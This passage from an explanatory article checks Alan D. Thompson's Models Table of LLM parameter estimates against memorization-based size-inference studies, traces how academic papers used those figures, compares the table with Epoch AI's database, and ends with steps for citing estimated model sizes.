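Li's line does overestimate the size of some open models. It puts DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284B parameters, at 1.5T, about five times too high. But for Thompson's figures to be right, the line would have to be about six times too high for o1 and seven times too high for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It underestimates Grok-3, a closed model whose size is public, at 2.1T instead of 3T. Li also found that the number of obscure facts recalled by open models of a given size did not increase between 2023 and 2026, and Sturb and LawrenceC confirmed this. Better training data therefore doesn't seem to have greatly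 increased the number of facts stored per parameter, at least on average.

The reply is also wrong to describe Li's figure for o1 as below the consensus. The April figure was 3.5T, more than 17 times Thompson's own 200B. Thompson also says that agreement between independent methods raises an estimate's confidence grade in the paid table. But if disagreement with Li only shows that the two methods measure different things, agreement shouldn't count for much.

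He is more justified in not relying on any single result from Li. In the revision, the same DeepSeek-V4-Pro weights come out at 2.2T with reasoning on and 181B with reasoning off. The April estimates for successive versions of GPT-5 were similarly uneven: 4.1T for GPT-5, 1.3T for GPT-5.1, 1.0T for GPT-5.4 and 9.7T for GPT-5.5.

Thompson lists all four at 3T, but their sizes may differ. Li compared the wrong answers that pairs of models gave to obscure questions. When GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 56% of the time, as expected of models that share weights. For GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 the figure was under 10%, which is typical of unrelated models. OpenAI may therefore have trained them separately and at different sizes, although the comparisons between successive versions rest on only 11 to 48 shared errors each. The revised range for GPT-5.1 is 0.2T to 2.0T,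 so Thompson's 3T looks too high for that model.

### Testing sizes with famous texts

Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, used famous texts instead of obscure facts. He gave models fragments of 4 to 24 words from 37 such texts, including *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution, and asked for the next word. Nearly every model was trained on these texts, and larger models memorize them better.

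He used 19 dense open models to build two tests. One fits a curve that converts a model's accuracy into a size, then halves the result to be safe. The other compares the model with each dense model in turn and finds the largest one that it clearly beats. He takes the higher of the two results as a lower bound on total parameters. Two of these bounds are above Thompson's figures:

| Model | *Models Table* | Bound from the curve | Bound from direct comparison |
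|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80B | 72B | 104B |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 200B | 319B | 405B |

Thompson and Nikolić didn't assess exactly the same versions. Thompson's 80B is for the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Nikolić tested the model without the preview label. For Gemini 3 Flash, Nikolić tested the preview and Thompson's figure is for the model without the label. Google could have changed the size between preview and release, but it would have to have done so for both models to explain both conflicts.

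The bounds are fairly firm. They held for 15 of the 16 open MoE models Nikolić tried, not all 16 as he reports. The exception is WizardLM-2-8x22B, which he lists at 176B, apparently by multiplying 8 by 22. Its actual size is 141B, as Thompson lists it, which is below Nikolić's bound of 151B. That bound came from the curve. The direct comparison gave a bound of 124B, which holds. Among dense models, 83% to 91% of the direct comparisons that identified a larger model were right, depending on how big a difference in size counts.

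The 405B bound is less reliable if fine-tuning damaged the recall of the models behind it, because they would then be easier to beat. Both 405B models that Nikolić used are versions of Llama 3.1 that Nous Research fine-tuned, and on Li's questions they recall only as much as models of 58B and 22B. They did much better on famous texts, however. When Nikolić left out each dense model in turn and predicted its size from the rest, every prediction was within a factor of two.

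The conflict is minor for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only one of the tests contradicts Thompson's 80B estimate, which by his own account covers anything up to about 120B. For Gemini 3 Flash, both tests give sizes above 300B, the top of his usual range for a 200B entry, so his 200B figure is very likely too low.

A lower bound is much less useful for spotting an overestimate. Nikolić's bound for GPT-5.4 is 111B, less than 4% of Thompson's 3T estimate. For the open MoE models, the bound was never below 11% of the true size. Li's revised range for GPT-5.4 is 0.3T to 3.4T, so 3T is near the top. Neither result rules out 3T, but both suggest that GPT-5.4 is smaller.

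Response times may eventually provide another check. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined response times with the probabilities that some APIs return for each token. They estimated the sizes of open models above 3B parameters with an average error of about 53%.

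## How researchers, journalists and hobbyists use the figures, and how to cite one

Thompson calls the *Models Table* the "definitive LLM data reference" and says that MIT, Harvard, Apple and Microsoft trust it, citing one paper for each. Researchers at those institutions wrote the papers, but none is an endorsement by the institution. The MIT team used his numbers in its calculations, while the Microsoft and Apple teams used web estimates, including his, to label models by size. The Harvard paper's main results rest on other data.

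### The MIT study

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, asked why some language models score higher than others. (Neil Thompson has no known relation to Alan D. Thompson.) They collected MMLU-Pro scores for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and calculated each model's training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. They then used a regression to divide the differences in scores into four parts: compute, progress shared by the whole field, the developer's own methods (the "secret sauce") and whatever those three didn't explain.

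They concluded that compute explains 80–90% of performance among the leading models. Developers' own methods matter more for small models. Small developers would need about 60 times as much compute to match Nvidia or Microsoft, the two most efficient developers.

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which tested open models under uniform conditions until March 2025, supplied most of the scores and parameter counts. The team collected token counts by hand from model cards and papers. They used Thompson's parameter and token estimates only for 16 closed models, because they knew of no other source. They warned that these estimates carry "substantial uncertainty", repeated the analysis with the other 793 models, and got the same qualitative results.

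Sixteen models are only 2% of the sample, so many of the findings barely depend on them. For example, the compute needed to reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold between Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's Minitron 4B, and that comparison uses the same two models with or without Thompson's figures.

The study's most quotable number does depend on Thompson's figures. Mertens and colleagues report that the compute behind the top model grew by a factor of about 5,000, from 10^23.9 FLOP for Meta's Llama 2 70B to 10^27.6 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Without the 16 models, the top model is DeepSeek-V3, at 10^25.8, even though GPT-4.5 has the higher score, so GPT-4.5 was evidently one of the 16. Leaving it out cuts the growth to about 80-fold.

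The GPT-4.5 figure is almost certainly too high. In a 2025 list of the largest training runs, Epoch AI put the model at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 60 times lower. Epoch AI derived that number from benchmark scores, so the MIT team could not sensibly have used it to explain benchmark scores.

Hardware estimates provide a better check. In an analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that the company trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, a reasonable assumption for a large training run, they performed between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP. At the same rate, 100,000 H100s would have needed more than three years to reach 10^27.6 FLOP.

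The study's regression shows how much this matters. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a model's score, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the score to its distance from 100%. The table below applies that rate to different compute figures for the top model.

| Top model and source of its compute figure | Compute (FLOP) | Growth since Llama 2 70B | Gain from compute | Actual gain |
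|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, MIT study | 4.0 × 10^27 | 5,000× | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.5, Epoch AI from hardware | 1.2–5.6 × 10^26 | 150–700× | 1.7–2.2 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.5, Epoch AI from benchmarks | 6.4 × 10^25 | 80× | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3, MIT study | 6.3 × 10^25 | 80× | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3, active parameters only | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4× | 0.5 | 1.8 |

Compute accounts for more than the entire improvement using the study's figure for GPT-4.5, and for roughly 60% to 90% using Epoch AI's figures. Compute is still the largest factor, so the main conclusion holds with a more plausible estimate, though in a weaker form.

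The repeat analysis is less reassuring than it seems, because the study's compute figure for DeepSeek-V3, 10^25.8, matches a calculation with all 671B parameters, and the model uses only 37B for each token. With 37B parameters and the model's 14.8T training tokens, compute accounts for only about a quarter of the gain over Llama 2 70B. This is a rough calculation, because correcting every MoE model in the data would also change the rate of 0.79. The appendix also misprints the actual gain as 2.5, the same as for GPT-4.5, but the scores beside it (30.2% and 73.2%) work out to 1.8.

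Thompson's entry for GPT-4.5 may not be the only cause of the inflated figure. The entry is his estimate of total parameters (4,500B in the June 2026 copy), and if GPT-4.5 is an MoE model, the formula should use a smaller number. But anyone who repeats the 5,000-fold growth is relying on a product of his estimates that is probably 7 to 60 times too high.

### Microsoft, Apple and Harvard

Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2025), in *MEDEC*, tested whether language models can find and correct mistakes in medical notes. They gave approximate sizes for the closed models they tested, which they took from five web pages, including Thompson's page on o1. They wrote that they "cannot vouch for their accuracy" and included the sizes only as context. They did not match each size to a page, and only some of the sizes agree with the *Models Table*:

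| Model | MEDEC paper | *Models Table*, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.76T | 1.76T |
| GPT-4o | 200B | 200B |
| GPT-4o mini | 8B | 8B |
| o1-preview | 300B | 200B |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 175B | 400B |
| ChatGPT | 175B | 20B |

Thompson may have changed some of these entries since the paper came out, so we can't tell from the differences which numbers came from him. The sizes affect how the paper lays out its medical results, but not the results themselves. Ben Abacha and colleagues grouped Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ChatGPT with models of "100–300B". By Thompson's current figures, one is too big for that group and the other is far too small.

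*UI-JEPA* (Fu, Anantha and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Apple, cites Thompson's newsletter, *The Memo*, rather than the table. It presents a 4.4B model that takes a recording of a phone screen and generates a description of what the user is trying to do. The paper compares this model with GPT-4 Turbo, listed at 880B, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, listed at more than 70B. A footnote describes the sizes as estimates from public information and cites the issue of *The Memo* about Claude 3 Opus. That model came out three months before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so "more than 70B" was probably a guess based on an earlier model.

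The June 2026 table lists GPT-4 Turbo at 70B, less than a twelfth of the 880B in the Apple paper. The Apple paper cites Thompson's work as its source for 880B, and the table is also his, but a reader who finds both figures might take them for independent estimates. The paper also prints 880B in its results tables without marking it as an estimate, so a reader who goes straight to the results will miss the footnote.

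The Harvard paper, with co-authors at Stanford, took the least from the Models Table. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the highest score a developer can realistically expect from a given amount of training compute. They used results for about 5,000 models, mainly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and tested more than 2,000 others themselves.

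The paper names LifeArchitect.ai in its introduction as an example of a public leaderboard for leading models, and again under one chart in an appendix. The chart's caption credits the evaluation data to Thompson's site and the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but the accompanying text credits Epoch AI. The reference list does not include Thompson. The chart is a side analysis, and removing it would not change the paper's main findings.

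### Journalists and hobbyists

Ben Abacha and colleagues put GPT-4o at 200B in their Microsoft paper, but they took their model sizes only from public articles, according to the footnote. A journalist could easily mistake this outsider's estimate for inside information, because Microsoft owned the data centres OpenAI used in 2024, as Epoch AI notes, and would be expected to know the model's size. If a news story attributed the figure to Microsoft, other writers could cite the story as confirmation of Thompson's 200B, when the number may have started on his own site.

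Thompson also publishes charts of model sizes and lets anyone reuse them as long as the citation stays in place. A news outlet that reuses a chart still needs to say which sizes are estimates, preferably in the headline or caption, because few readers will look up Thompson's rule about italics.

LLM Timeline, a hobbyist's site that reuses the table's data, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro as "3000B" and "open". It doesn't mark the size as an estimate, so a closed model of undisclosed size looks like an open model of known size.

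A site or dataset built from the table should have a column that marks each size as disclosed or estimated, and another that gives the date the table was copied. Readers can easily mistake the "Public?" column for a statement about the licence, so a name such as "available to use" is safer, with the licence in a separate column.

### Thompson's table and Epoch AI's database

The main alternative to Thompson's table is Epoch AI's database of more than 3,700 machine-learning models of all kinds. In its acknowledgements, Epoch AI credits the table as one of the places where it found models to include.

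Thompson's free table and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* differ most in how they show uncertainty. Thompson's table marks every estimate the same way, with italics. Epoch AI's has three confidence levels for training compute, parameters and dataset size. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 of the true value, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 30. These margins are much wider than Thompson's and look more realistic. Epoch AI's two estimates for GPT-4.5 differ by a factor of between 2 and 9, which would fit within "Likely" but fall outside Thompson's usual range.

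Epoch AI also explains individual entries. It lists Claude Opus 4's training compute as 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and labels the figure speculative. It reasons that Anthropic probably trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 1 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and that Opus 4, as a larger model, must have taken more. Because Epoch AI publishes this reasoning, readers can disagree with it. Thompson lists the same model at 6,000B parameters, but his methodology page doesn't explain how he arrived at that figure.

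When Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores, it also publishes a test of the method. It fits a curve to some of the models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to predict the compute of the rest. The predictions are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 times the true figure.

Epoch AI sometimes gives no number. It judged that GPT-4.1, o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP, but left their compute blank because it had too little information to estimate it. Thompson gives a size for all four, and Li's test suggests that three of those sizes are too low. Leaving a figure blank is less useful to readers who need a number, but it avoids misleading them with a wrong one.

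Thompson's table has advantages too, especially its speed and its coverage of small and obscure language models. Which source is better depends on the job:

| Job | Best source |
|---|---|
| Find out which language models came out recently | *Models Table* |
| Get the size of an open model | The lab's paper or model card, which the *Models Table* links to |
| Get a rough size for a closed model | *Models Table*, as one person's estimate |
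| Get a model's training compute | Epoch AI |
| Study a trend across many models | Epoch AI, with a check on the speculative entries |
| Compare test scores | Model cards, or a tester that runs every model under the same conditions |

Epoch AI's work is also easier to republish, because its Creative Commons licence allows any use with credit, while the permission on Thompson's page applies to his charts.

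### How to cite a figure

These steps take a few minutes for a single number:

1. **Check the type.** Look in the live spreadsheet, not in a copy or export, to see whether the figure is in italics and therefore an estimate.
2. **Open the linked paper or model card.** If the number is there, cite that document and not the table.
3. **Establish whether the number is total or active parameters.** The free table always lists the total. For an MoE model, give the active count as well if the lab has published it.
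4. **Look for a later disclosure.** A lab or its chief executive may have revealed the size since Thompson made his estimate, as happened with Grok-3.
5. **Give a range and the date you read the table.** Thompson's usual range runs from half the listed figure to one and a half times it. The date matters because he sometimes changes an entry by a factor of ten.
6. **Credit an estimate to Thompson.** Name him in the sentence, and say that the lab has not disclosed the figure.

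DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 1,600B, is an easy case, because the linked technical report gives both the total and the active count. No range is necessary, and Thompson drops out of the citation because the lab is the better source:

> According to DeepSeek's technical report, DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 3,000B, takes more care. Google's documents can't confirm the number, so it belongs in italics, and the active count is unknown. Unless a search turns up a later statement from Google, the figure remains an estimate, with a range of 1.5T to 4.5T:

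> Alan D. Thompson of LifeArchitect.ai estimates that Gemini 3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters in total, within a range of roughly 1.5 to 4.5 trillion. Google has not disclosed the number. The estimate comes from his Models Table as of 5 June 2026.

A short article can say "an estimated 3 trillion parameters, according to Alan D. Thompson" and give the range and date in a note. In an article of any length, "Gemini 3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters" is wrong because it presents an estimate as a fact.

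A researcher who uses many rows can't write a sentence about each one, but can start as the MIT team did, by saying how many figures are estimates, publishing the dataset and repeating the analysis without the estimates. The researcher should also check whether any headline result starts or ends on an estimate. In the MIT study, one model out of 809 changed the growth figure from 80-fold to 5,000-fold.
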